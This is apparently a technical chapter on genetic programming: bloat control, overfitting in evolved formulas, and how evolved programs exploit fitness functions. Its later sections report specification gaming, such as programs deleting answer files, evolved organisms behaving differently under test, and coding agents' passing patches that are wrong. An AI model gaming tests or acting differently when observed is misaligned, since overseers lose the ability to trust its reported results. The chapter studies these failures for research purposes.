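### Choosing the whole distribution of sizes

Operator equalisation controls how many programs of each size the population contains. In the original version, which Dignum and Poli (2008), in *Operator Equalisation and Bloat Free GP*, introduced, the user sets a target number for each range of sizes. The system creates a child with the usual operators, then accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on its size. After each generation it updates these probabilities:

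new probability = old probability + 0.1 × (target number − actual number) / target number

If the target for a range is 200 programs and the population contains 300, the probability falls by 0.05. Populations of 10,000 programs reached a uniform spread of sizes within about 20 generations.

Fixed targets for program size stopped bloat, but their effect on fitness depended on the problem. Dignum and Poli compared several targets with an ordinary 100-node limit on two tasks. The first was to detect whether an even number of ten inputs were 1, with 1,024 test cases. The smallest programs could never get more than 512 right, and targets that favoured large programs beat the ordinary limit. The second was a regression problem with ten variables, and every target did worse than the ordinary limit. Small programs scored relatively well on it at first, although a perfect solution needed at least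 19 nodes. Ordinary GP explored short programs for 10 or 15 generations before moving to longer ones, and a fixed target prevented that shift.

A later version sets the targets itself, giving more places to program sizes with better average fitness. It also accepts a child into a full size range if the child is the best program there, and opens a new range if a child of that size is the best found so far. Silva (2011), in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation*, tested this version on predicting the percentage of an oral drug dose that reaches the bloodstream, using data on 260 drugs with 241 molecular measurements each. Average program length levelled off under operator equalisation but kept growing under standard GP.

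Silva expected operator equalisation's success to come from excluding tiny unfit programs and needlessly large ones, and combined two older methods to do the same. One crosses the same parents several times and keeps only the best children, and the other is the dynamic depth limit. The combination excluded most tiny programs but performed far worse than operator equalisation. This is evidence against crossover bias as the main cause of bloat on this problem, because if it were, removing the tiny programs should have slowed growth much more.

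The targets were almost flat because nearly every generation contained a few programs with enormous errors, which made the differences among the rest look negligible. For example, if three size ranges have average errors of 30, 40 and 1,000,000, the first two get nearly the same number of places. This had the unintended effect of keeping the system searching among short programs even after it had found better long ones.

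Silva then deliberately gave every size range the same target. The programs fitted the training data significantly better than those from any other method in the comparison, and their average length stayed about the same as under the original version. The methods did not differ significantly on new data. The better fit may simply come from more search, because operator equalisation generates many children that it rejects, some of them only after scoring them. PySR also spreads its search across sizes by penalising programs whose size is already common in the population.

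### Changing the operators and simplifying the result

Some methods prevent growth when the system creates a child. Size-fair crossover measures the branch it will remove and limits the size of the replacement, which directly counters removal bias. Hoist mutation always shrinks a program. Prune and plant cuts off a branch, puts a leaf in its place, and adds the branch to the population as a separate program. *Bloat Control Operators and Diversity in Genetic Programming* reports that prune and plant made trees much smaller on four sets of problems without lowering final fitness.

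Algebraic simplification shortens a formula without changing what it computes. In x(x + 1) + (x − x)(x + 8), one rule replaces x − x with 0, a second replaces 0 × (x + 8) with 0, and a third removes the added zero. The formula shrinks from thirteen nodes to five. Simplifying after a run can't disrupt the search, but it can't recover the time spent on large programs. Simplifying during a run saves time but can remove useful redundancy, so PySR does it only occasionally.

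Simplification rules must match the system's arithmetic. If division by zero returns 1, the formula (8 × x) / x gives 1 at x = 0 and 8 everywhere else, so reducing it to 8 would change its behaviour. A system can also replace a branch with a simpler one that gives the same output on every training point, but the two may differ on new data. Javed, Gobet and Lane, in *Simplification of genetic programs*, treat simplification mainly as a way to make programs easier to explain, with bloat control as an added benefit if the system simplifies carefully.

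### Small by the chosen measure

Any measure of size misses some kinds of complexity, and selection can favour programs that are complex in those ways. A depth limit, for example, allows bushy trees that stay shallow while gaining many nodes. A node count misses differences between operators. The formula exp(exp(x)) has three nodes and x(x + 1) has five, but the first grows far faster and is harder to reason about. A penalty on nodes therefore favours operators that pack a lot of behaviour into one node.

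Weighting complicated operators more heavily when measuring complexity helps, but someone has to choose the weights. Running time is another possible measure, and it includes repeated work that a node count misses, such as a short loop that runs a million times. But a fast program can still be long and hard to read. A smaller formula also doesn't necessarily predict better on new data.

### Methods that work on any kind of program

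Several methods of controlling growth need only a size count and a score: size limits, linear penalties, lexicographic selection, double tournament, the Tarpeian method, Pareto selection and operator equalisation. They work equally well on a formula, a list of instructions or a page of ordinary code. Depth limits and branch operators such as size-fair crossover need programs represented as trees, and algebraic simplification needs rules for the language the programs are written in.

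Operator equalisation discards many new programs, so it is unattractive when each one takes a lot of computation to produce. The Tarpeian method is most useful when scoring programs takes a lot of computation. The covariant penalty needs only program sizes and scores, but it keeps the average size constant only if the operators add as much code as they remove. If they add more, the penalty cancels the growth due to selection, but programs still get longer. A hard size limit works even then, because it applies to each program after the operators have finished.

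## When does an evolved formula overfit its data?

A formula overfits if some other formula has a larger error on the training data but a smaller error over all cases that could occur. De França uses this standard definition in *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025). Ordinary regression can overfit too, but symbolic regression also searches for the form of the formula, which gives it more ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

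### Noise, constants and poles

Suppose the ten points follow y = x² + x, but an instrument error turns the value at x = 3 from 12 into 13. The correct formula now has a total error of 1. The following formula has a total error of about 0.003:

x(x + 1) + 1/(1 + 1000(x − 3)²)

The extra term is a narrow spike that equals 1 at x = 3 and at most 0.001 at the other data points, so a search that selects for low error will choose the longer formula. Here the structure has fitted the noise, because the added term only reproduces one bad measurement.

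A formula's constants can fit noise even when its structure doesn't change. Take c · x(x + 1), and suppose the instrument records 121 instead of 110 at x = 10. The value of c that minimises the sum of squared errors is then 1.038 instead of 1. This change reduces the sum from 121 to 75 but makes every prediction 3.8% too high. The damage is limited because the formula has only one constant. A polynomial with ten constants can pass through all ten points and so reproduce every measurement error.

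A formula can also fit the data points well and be badly wrong between them. Adding 0.01/(x − 3.5) to x(x + 1) changes the outputs at the ten points by only 0.07 in total. If the measurement at x = 3 is slightly low and the one at x = 4 slightly high, the new term improves the fit. But the term has a pole at x = 3.5, so its size grows without limit as x approaches 3.5. At x = 3.5001 the formula gives 115.75 instead of 15.75. Protected division, which returns 1 when the divisor is zero, changes only the value at exactly 3.5. It keeps the program from crashing and so makes the pole harder to notice.

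The data don't constrain the formula outside their range. The term e^(x − 20) adds only 0.00005 at x = 10 but 22,026 at x = 30, where the correct value is 930.

### Checking for poles with interval arithmetic

In *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling*, Keijzer (2003) replaced protected operators with a check on each formula before scoring. The check uses interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of a formula's outputs from the ranges of its inputs. If x lies between 1 and 10, then x − 3.5 lies between −2.5 and 6.5. That range includes zero, so 0.01/(x − 3.5) may be infinite, and the system rejects the formula even if no data point lies near 3.5.

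The computed range always contains the true one, but it can be much too wide, because the method treats each appearance of a variable as independent. For x between −2 and 2, it puts x · x between −4 and 4, and so 1 + x · x between −3 and 5. Because that range includes zero, the method rejects the harmless formula 1/(1 + x · x). A separate squaring operator avoids this particular mistake.

Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos (2010), in *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic*, tested a refinement that tracks which quantities depend on the same input. This usually gives narrower ranges, so the system can also reject formulas whose outputs go too far beyond the training values. They allowed outputs to exceed the observed range by half its width on either side. For the ten points above, which run from 2 to 110, the limits would be −52 and 164.

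Each method ran 150 times on each of Keijzer's 15 test problems. For five of the problems, the table gives the share of runs in which the final formula predicted new data worse than a constant equal to the average.

| Target | Protected operators | Interval arithmetic | Affine arithmetic | Affine, with output limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3x sin(2πx), x from −3 to 3 | 72% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| arcsinh(x) | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
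| xy + sin((x − 1)(y − 1)) | 83% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| 6 sin(x) cos(y) | 98% | 33% | 43% | 4% |
| 8/(2 + x² + y²) | 84% | 10% | 8% | 0% |

The range checks only partly explain the good results, because the last three methods also used Keijzer's linear scaling, which finds the best a and b in a + b · f(x) before scoring f. Neither scaling nor range checks were reliable alone. On 6 sin(x) cos(y), the output limits raised the average training error to 53% of the error of a constant prediction, compared with 36% under plain interval arithmetic.

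Better tuning of constants can make poles a bigger problem. Without interval arithmetic, Keijzer found extreme errors in 98% of runs on arcsinh(x), while Pennachin and colleagues found them in 7% at most. Pennachin and colleagues suspect that Keijzer's system, which was better at adjusting constants, was also better at placing poles exactly between training points.

### How many formulas could fit by luck

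Even without poles, a search that considers more formulas is more likely to find one that fits by luck. Learning theory puts a limit on this effect. Give each case a loss between 0 and 1, and define the gap as a formula's average loss over all possible cases minus its average loss on m independent training cases. For a single formula chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the gap exceeds ε with probability at most e^(−2mε²). If the search can choose from a set H of |H| formulas, the probability that any of them exceeds ε is at most |H| times as large. Setting that product equal to d and solving for ε gives

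gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / 2m)

With probability at least 1 − d, this holds for every formula in the set at once, so it holds for whichever one the search picks.

The next step is to count the formulas. A tree with k two-branch operators has k + 1 leaves, and the number of possible shapes is the Catalan number, which is 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 for k from 1 to 5. With four operators and five leaf symbols to choose from,

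|H| = Catalan(k) × 4^k × 5^(k+1)

The table uses m = 200 training cases and d = 0.05.

| Operators (k) | Nodes | Number of formulas | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One formula fixed in advance | any | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 5 | 4,000 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 11 | 672 million | 0.24 |
| 6 | 13 | 42 billion | 0.26 |
| 20 | 41 | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | 0.47 |

The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the count. About 750 training cases would bring the value for twenty operators back to 0.24.

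### Separating structure from constants

This argument fails once the system tunes constants, because a constant can take infinitely many values. Nomura and colleagues handle the two choices separately. For formulas with at most s nodes and a depth of at most D, they prove that with probability at least 1 − d

expected loss ≤ training loss + C₁RG√(s/m) + C₂B√(ln|T|/m) + C₃√(ln(1/d)/m)

The term with |T|, the number of allowed tree structures, accounts for choosing a structure. It resembles the counting bound, with B as the largest output any formula can produce. The term with RG accounts for fitting the constants. R limits how large the constants can be, and G measures how much the output changes when the constants change. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed numbers.

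Formulas of similar size can have very different values of G. At x = 2, raising c from 1 to 1.1 increases exp(exp(cx)) from about 1,618 to 8,308, but changes sin(cx) by only 0.1. A little noise in a constant therefore does far more harm in the first formula. The proof also assumes that outputs are bounded, which excludes formulas with poles. Interval arithmetic helps with both problems by removing formulas with unbounded outputs and discouraging unstable ones.

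A depth limit D reduces the number of structures, though often not by much. In the proof, the number of tree shapes with s nodes grows roughly like ρ^s, where ρ = 4cos²(π/(D + 2)). Without a depth limit, ρ is 4. A limit of 5 lowers it to 3.25, but a limit of 17, a common setting in classical GP, lowers it only to 3.89.

The bound covers the worst case over every allowed formula, so the real gap may be much smaller. It also leaves C₁, C₂ and C₃ unspecified, so we can't use it to calculate a figure like the 0.24 above. Its main use is to show which design choices should matter.

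### Why shorter is not always safer

Both bounds rise with the size limit, so Nomura and colleagues say bloat may increase the risk of overfitting. But the bounds are based on the number of trees, and different trees can behave identically, so a shorter formula isn't necessarily safer.

The formulas x(x + 1) and x(x + 1) + (x − x)(x + 8) give the same output for every x, but the first has two operators and the second has six. If x, 1 and 8 are among the five leaf symbols, the counting bound is 0.17 for the first formula's set and 0.26 for the second's. Because the outputs are identical, the true gaps are equal and the tighter bound covers both. The added code is an intron, which lengthens the program without giving it any new way to fit noise. Even very small trees can be duplicates. With the operators +, − and × and the leaves x and 1, the twelve trees with one operator compute only nine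 different functions.

A formula's length can be a poor measure of its complexity even when all its code is effective. *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing* (Sambo, Azad and colleagues, 2021) compares 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x with sin(x). The first expression is longer, but it simplifies to the straight line 21x, while sin(x) is a wave.

A size limit can still reduce overfitting if it excludes formulas that would have fitted the noise, but not if it only removes inert code.

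### Bloat and overfitting measured separately

Langdon's multiplexer runs are a clear case of bloat without overfitting. Selection tested programs on all 64 possible inputs, so there were no unseen inputs on which they could do worse. The trees still grew to hundreds of thousands of nodes.

Evolved programs can overfit without bloat, which contradicted what many researchers expected. In *Using Operator Equalisation for Prediction of Drug Toxicity with Genetic Programming*, Vanneschi and Silva (2009) hypothesised that bloat might cause overfitting and keep the search from finding simpler, more general solutions. In *Operator equalisation, bloat and overfitting*, Silva and Vanneschi (2009) examined the relationship by comparing standard GP with two versions of operator equalisation, a size-control method, on data about how much of an oral drug reaches the bloodstream. Both versions eliminated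 bloat and produced smaller programs without worsening predictions on new data. But the bloat-free system still overfitted, according to the review in Magessi's *Controlling Functional Complexity for Overfitting Avoidance in Genetic Programming* (2024).

Silva's method, which sets equal targets for every program length, also improved only the fit to the training data on the same prediction problem, while average length hardly changed. The gap between training and test results can therefore widen even when program size stays the same.

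Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring Bloat, Overfitting and Functional Complexity in Genetic Programming*, proposed a measure for each of the three quantities in their title and tested them on an artificial function of two variables and two real regression problems with many variables. Their overfitting measure compares the current gap between training and validation error with the gap at the generation that had the lowest validation error so far. Validation error is calculated on cases that selection does not use. If the training error was 10 and the validation error 12 at that generation, and they are now 6 and 15, the gap has grown from 2 to 9, so the measure equals 7. The measure is zero whenever the validation error reaches a new low or is lower than the training error. The result depends on the particular split of the data.

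*Symbolic Regression for Knowledge Discovery* (Kronberger, 2010) reports both the sizes and the scores of evolved formulas. Each method had thirty runs, in which populations of 2,000 formulas evolved for 100 generations on Boston house prices and on a chemical dataset. The score, R², is the squared correlation between predicted and true values, and it runs from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The table shows averages for the formulas that fitted the training data best. The last two methods act only when they detect overfitting.

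| Method | Housing: nodes | Training R² | Test R² | Chemical: nodes | Training R² | Test R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No size control | 2,207 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,543 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Limit of 250 nodes | 227 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 205 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Size penalty, when overfitting | 83 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 97 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Pruning, when overfitting | 64 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 105 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

On the housing data, the fixed limit made formulas about a tenth as long, but the gap between training and test scores grew from 0.15 to 0.33. The limit seems to have helped the search fit the training data, but none of that improvement carried over to new houses. On the chemical data, the gap barely changed. Even very small formulas can overfit. Another version of the system produced housing formulas averaging only 26 nodes, which scored 0.76 on the training data and 0.38 on the test data.

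### Validation sets and penalties that switch on

The most direct remedy is to hold back some cases, score formulas on them, and return the formula that scores best. The counting argument explains why this works. If a run compares the best formula from each of 100 generations on 200 validation cases, the largest gap is 0.14 (again with d = 0.05), regardless of the formulas' length or number of constants, because only 100 formulas are compared. Comparing all 200,000 formulas from a run of Kronberger's size would raise the gap to 0.19, still well below the 0.47 for formulas with twenty operators. The guarantee holds only if the validation cases were not used to evolve the formulas.

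Kronberger found this simple and practical but wasteful. If overfitting starts early, the system spends the rest of the run on formulas it will never return. Stopping after a set number of generations without a new best validation score saves time but can end a run that would have improved later.

Kronberger's alternative was to detect and respond to overfitting during the run. The system ranks the population by training score and by validation score, then computes the correlation between the two rankings. When the correlation is high, choosing parents by training score also tends to choose formulas that predict well. In one run on the housing data, the correlation was 0.65 in the first generation, peaked at 0.82 in the eighth and had fallen to −0.06 by the ninetieth. When the correlation is below 0.35, the system turns on the size penalty, which reduces average length by 5% per generation.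 Above 0.65, it turns the penalty off and allows length to rise by 5% per generation. One weakness is that the correlation is also low when all the formulas are poor or nearly identical.

The improvements in the table are modest. The switched penalty raised the test score from 0.30 to 0.35 on the housing data and from 0.43 to 0.45 on the chemical data, with overlapping confidence intervals in both cases. A constant penalty, in a variant with stricter rules for accepting children, scored higher on the housing data, at 0.42. Kronberger, Kommenda and Affenzeller (2011), in *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression*, conclude that the switched penalty alleviates overfitting on their two datasets. But according to de França, they saw no significant difference between runs with no penalty, a constant penalty and a switched penalty. The warning signal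 therefore looks more useful than the penalty it switches on, which still relies on length.

### Measuring behaviour instead of length

If length is a poor guide to overfitting, a system could instead penalise functional complexity, which is how irregular a formula's outputs are. Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva measure this by changes in slope. They sort the data by one variable, compute the slope between each pair of neighbouring points, and add up the differences between consecutive slopes. Magessi uses the average difference instead of the sum, and adds the results for all the variables in the formula. The table shows Magessi's measure calculated at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

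| Formula | Outputs | Slopes | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x | 21, 42, 63, 84 | 21, 21, 21 | 0 |
| sin(x) | 0.84, 0.91, 0.14, −0.76 | 0.07, −0.77, −0.90 | 0.48 |
| x(x + 1) | 2, 6, 12, 20 | 4, 6, 8 | 2 |

The measure correctly gives the long straight line a complexity of zero. But it gives x(x + 1) a higher complexity than the wave, largely because x(x + 1) has bigger outputs and doubling a formula's outputs doubles its measured complexity. The measure also doesn't detect anything between data points. On the ten points from x = 1 to x = 10, x(x + 1) has a complexity of 2.00 with or without the pole at 3.5, so a system that uses the measure still needs interval arithmetic.

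Tests of functional complexity as an indicator of overfitting have given mixed results. In *An empirical study of functional complexity as an indicator of overfitting*, Trujillo and colleagues (2011) found that the slope measure and another based on local irregularity were generally poor indicators, although the second might detect extreme cases. Magessi had more success using the slope measure to guide selection. In experiments on eight datasets, two methods that selected for both low error and low complexity reduced overfitting compared with standard GP. A measure that predicts overfitting poorly across formulas can still be useful in selection, because it steers the search away from some of the formulas that fit noise.

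Vanneschi and Castelli (2021), in *Soft target and functional complexity reduction*, measured a formula's functional complexity by comparing distances between inputs with distances between the corresponding outputs. Minimising this complexity often reduced overfitting but never eliminated it. The same was true of soft targets, which mix outputs from earlier in the run into the values the formulas have to match. Combining the two methods eliminated overfitting on every problem they studied. They also found no correlation between a formula's size and how well it predicted new data.

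Sambo and colleagues measured a formula's complexity by its running time, which reflects both its length and how long its operators take to run. Their system scored many formulas in parallel and added each one to the population as soon as its scoring finished, so fast formulas entered sooner. On all six test problems, it produced more accurate formulas than standard GP or GP with bloat control. Bloat control produced the simplest formulas, but they were less accurate on new data.

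### Treating accuracy and size as separate goals

De França added multi-objective search, which looks for the whole Pareto front, to an existing symbolic regression system and tested it on 122 problems from SRBench, with ten runs each. The system restricts formulas to ratios of simple sums. The original version had still overfitted some of the smallest datasets, with a perfect R² on the training data and a negative R² on the test data. R², the coefficient of determination, is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

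The choice among the many formulas in a front matters. The table shows the formulas that three versions of the system returned for one small dataset.

| Version | Formula | Training R² | Test R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the front | A ratio with four sine terms and an exponential | 0.87 | −0.43 |
| Smallest within 95% of the best accuracy | 12111.8 − 11898.06e^(1/x₄) − 7.07 sin(x₁⁴x₂³) − 3.52 sin(x₃⁴) | 0.74 | 0.20 |
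| Most accurate, with a size penalty | 201.08 − 1061.77 tanh(1/x₄) | 0.64 | 0.53 |

In this example the shortest formula does predict best. The longer ones contain terms such as sin(x₁⁴x₂³), which can oscillate many times between neighbouring data points and so fit almost any noise. The extra length of these formulas is effective code, so removing it changes the predictions.

The penalty also prevented some of the worst failures. De França lists the worst of ten runs for each of 17 small datasets. That run's test score was negative on twelve datasets without the penalty and on six with it. Across the small datasets, the best compromise was to return the smallest formula within 95% of the best accuracy, but its advantage was slight, and the differences among the top 15 methods were not statistically significant.

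## How do evolved programs exploit a fitness function?

Fitness exploitation looks like overfitting from the outside, because both give a bad program a good score. The test measures the wrong thing when a program exploits it, whereas an overfitted program has passed a sound test that covers too few cases.

Suppose the task is to sort lists of numbers, and the fitness function checks only whether the numbers in each output are in ascending order. One candidate program stores the sorted versions of the ten test lists and returns any other list unchanged. It passes all ten tests but fails on almost every new list, so a larger set of tests would catch it. Another program always returns an empty list, which has no numbers out of order, so it would pass however many tests were added.

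The difference between a program's real error and the error that selection sees has two parts:

task error − measured error on the selection cases = (measured error on all cases − measured error on the selection cases) + (task error − measured error on all cases)

The first bracket is overfitting. For evolved formulas, the bounds on it fall in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of cases. The second bracket is exploitation, which doesn't depend on m, so only a change to the scoring rule or to what the programs can do will reduce it.

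Adding more data of the same kind also repeats any flaw in how the data are produced. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes neural networks that had to learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored nearly all of their inputs. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score well by eating every other object. More objects in the same order would not have helped, but randomizing the order did.

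### Exploits by kind of gap

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers who work with digital evolution for stories of surprising results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Because they chose the stories for surprise, the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

Evolved programs can exploit weak tests in a fitness function. GenProg, which uses genetic programming to repair faulty programs, scores each patch by the number of tests the patched program passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order, GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which has no items out of order.

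A measure of movement can be just as weak. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to walk and scored them on their average ground speed over ten seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some turning somersaults to get further. Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some of the winners had a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air without jumping.

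Evolved programs can also exploit a fitness function when the score depends on something they can change. In one GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the right answers, which were stored in text files. One program deleted those files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and to the others in the population. In a 1997 tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board, one evolved player opened with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

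A program can also behave differently when it is being tested. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent, in the environment where the organisms lived.

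A proxy for running time creates the same problem as a proxy for success. One GenProg fitness function limited programs' processor time to stop them from running for too long. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

Many of the remaining cases come from errors in simulators. Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which advances motion in small time steps as if nothing changed within a step. The resulting errors build up in fast movements, and some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly and gain speed from the accumulated error. Nick Cheney and colleagues used a simulator that took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Their creatures evolved to have only a few cells, sink slightly into the ground between steps, and drift along on the force of the simulator pushing them back out.

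Evolved controllers have exploited simulators too. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Programs scored better if they put less stress on the plane and pilot. Some applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. More recently, a team at the University of Freiburg evolved a policy that played the Atari game Q\*bert by choosing moves from the pixels on the screen. The policy finished the first level in a particular way that stopped the game from advancing but kept adding points. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

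A suspiciously good score can come from a program that solves the problem correctly. Babak Hodjat's system evolved solutions to a multiplexer problem that seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected a fault in the scoring, but the smallest solution passed when they tested it on every possible case. It relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules, which was unexpected but legitimate.

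### How many passing patches are correct

Automated program repair can supply the missing rate, because researchers can recheck the patches that a system reported as successful. In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) rechecked those patches and patches from two other systems that relied on the same kind of test.

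| System | How it searches | Patches checked | Pass the original tests, properly run | Of those, only delete functionality | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Genetic programming | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | Random search | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | Deterministic search | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's incorrect patches correspond to the two brackets of the equation. Of its 414 patches, 304 (73%) exploited faulty scoring, which recorded them as passing tests that they failed. Another 105 (25%) overfitted, passing the tests but failing on other inputs. Only 5 patches (1%) were correct, and they covered 2 of the 105 defects.

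All 304 false successes came from two of the programs under repair. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the tool exited normally, without checking the image. This led to 137 of the false successes. The other 167 came from the interpreter for the PHP language. The script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could affect the script testing it. GenProg accepted a patch if part of the script's exit code was zero, which could happen even when the script had crashed.

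Most of the overfitted patches removed a faulty feature that only one test exercised. In one case, the patches deleted a badly written check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that an attacker could use to run their own code. To show how little the search was contributing, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only delete functionality. It produced passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

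Genetic programming's operators can't be the main cause, because the systems that used random and deterministic search had the same problem. GenProg's fitness function also gave evolution little guidance. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so only a patch that passed every test could score higher than the original program. The common factor was that all three systems accepted any patch that passed the tests.

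Qi and colleagues then repaired the scoring, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the defects where it had failed. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. Better scoring eliminated the wrong patches but led to no correct ones, possibly because GenProg couldn't express them. Another system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's search space.

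Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting separately in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), using tests that did check the answers. They took students' faulty versions of six short C programs, each with two independent sets of tests. They had GenProg repair the programs using the instructor's tests, then ran the repaired programs on the other set. The median patch passed all the instructor's tests but only 75% of the independent ones (the mean was 68.7%). Repairs that used more of the instructor's tests overfitted less, as the first bracket predicts. Stripping unnecessary code from the patches didn't significantly change overfitting, which is further evidence that bloat and overfitting are separate problems. The students' own corrections overfitted about as much as GenProg's.

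One of the student programs was supposed to return the median of three numbers. This time GenProg repaired it using the other set, which had six tests, of which the program failed only (2, 0, 1). One patch made the program return the third number in almost every case where the second was smaller than the first. Among the six tests, only (2, 0, 1) has a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number, so the patched program passed them all. The expected outputs were correct, but six tests were too few to reveal the patch's fault. For (6, 2, 8), the patched program returns 8, whereas the unpatched program correctly returned 6.

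Later repair systems also have low rates of correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers judge patches. In one of them, only 83 of 1,988 passing patches (about 4%) from a repair tool called PraPR were correct. The review also cites *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) as finding that wrong patches that pass outnumber correct ones by orders of magnitude. A system that stops at an early passing patch will therefore usually stop at a wrong one.

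Coding agents, in which a language model edits the program, do much better. They are usually tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three agents. When they ran all the developers' tests instead of only the files the benchmark uses, 7.8% of the patches failed. They also found that 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix, though different behaviour isn't always wrong. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 unclear. From the clear errors, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect.

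A later audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), strengthened the tests for half of the 500 problems and rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The best agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. The lower score depends on the new tests being fair. According to Wu and colleagues, *SWE-ABS* first had to revise or remove its new tests for 53 problems because they required some peculiarity of the human fix.

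So perhaps one passing patch in five or ten is wrong for recent agents, compared with nearly all of them for GenProg. One likely reason is that the agents work from a written description of the problem and never see the benchmark's tests, so they can't search for patches that merely pass them. Repeatedly revising patches to pass visible tests does seem to do some harm. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, agents chose patches using tests that a model had generated. Among the patches that passed these tests, 21.8% failed a hidden evaluation with one model and 33.0% with another. After repeated revision against the same tests, the shares rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. The increase is small, and the set of passing patches had changed.

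More tests help only if their expected answers are right. Wu and colleagues report a study that gave a repair system extra tests generated automatically from the faulty program. The repairs did less damage to features that already worked in 16 of 19 relevant cases. But they fixed the original fault more completely in only two cases and less completely in two, because the expected answers in tests generated from a faulty program can include the faulty behaviour.

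### Why one exploit fills a population

A single exploiting program might seem harmless among hundreds of honest ones, but selection multiplies it quickly. In a tournament of seven, the program with the top score loses only if none of the seven draws picks it. If its share of the population is P, that happens with probability (1 − P)⁷, so its expected share after one round of selection is 1 − (1 − P)⁷. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, solve this for tournaments of any size s after t generations:

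share after t generations = 1 − (1 − P₀)^(s^t)

P₀ is the starting share. With one top-scoring program in a population of 500, P₀ is 0.002.

| Generation | Expected share | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 7 |
| 2 | 9.3% | 47 |
| 3 | 49.7% | 248 |
| 4 | 99.2% | 496 |

The population is unlikely to lose the exploit by chance. Selection in the first generation draws 3,500 programs for 500 tournaments, and the chance that the exploit is never drawn is about one in 1,100. Günter Rudolph defines the takeover time as the expected number of rounds before copies of the best individual fill the population. For a population of n and tournaments of size s, Goldberg and Deb estimate it as (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s, which gives 4.1 generations here. Tournaments of two would delay the takeover to 11.6 generations but would not prevent it.

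These figures assume selection alone, but in a real run crossover and mutation break some of the copies. Goldberg and Deb allow for this by multiplying the growth due to selection by the share of copies that survive. A rare top-scoring program gets about seven copies per generation, so the exploit will still spread if more than one in seven of them keeps it. Some exploits are hard to break. If a program returns an empty list on its first line, changes to the rest of its code can't affect the score because that code never runs.

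The takeover also eliminates partial solutions, because a half-working sorting program loses every tournament against one that returns an empty list. After four generations, almost nothing remains from which to evolve a real solution. When the answer files were deleted, by contrast, every program got a perfect score, so selection had no differences to act on.

### Why formulas seldom exploit their scores

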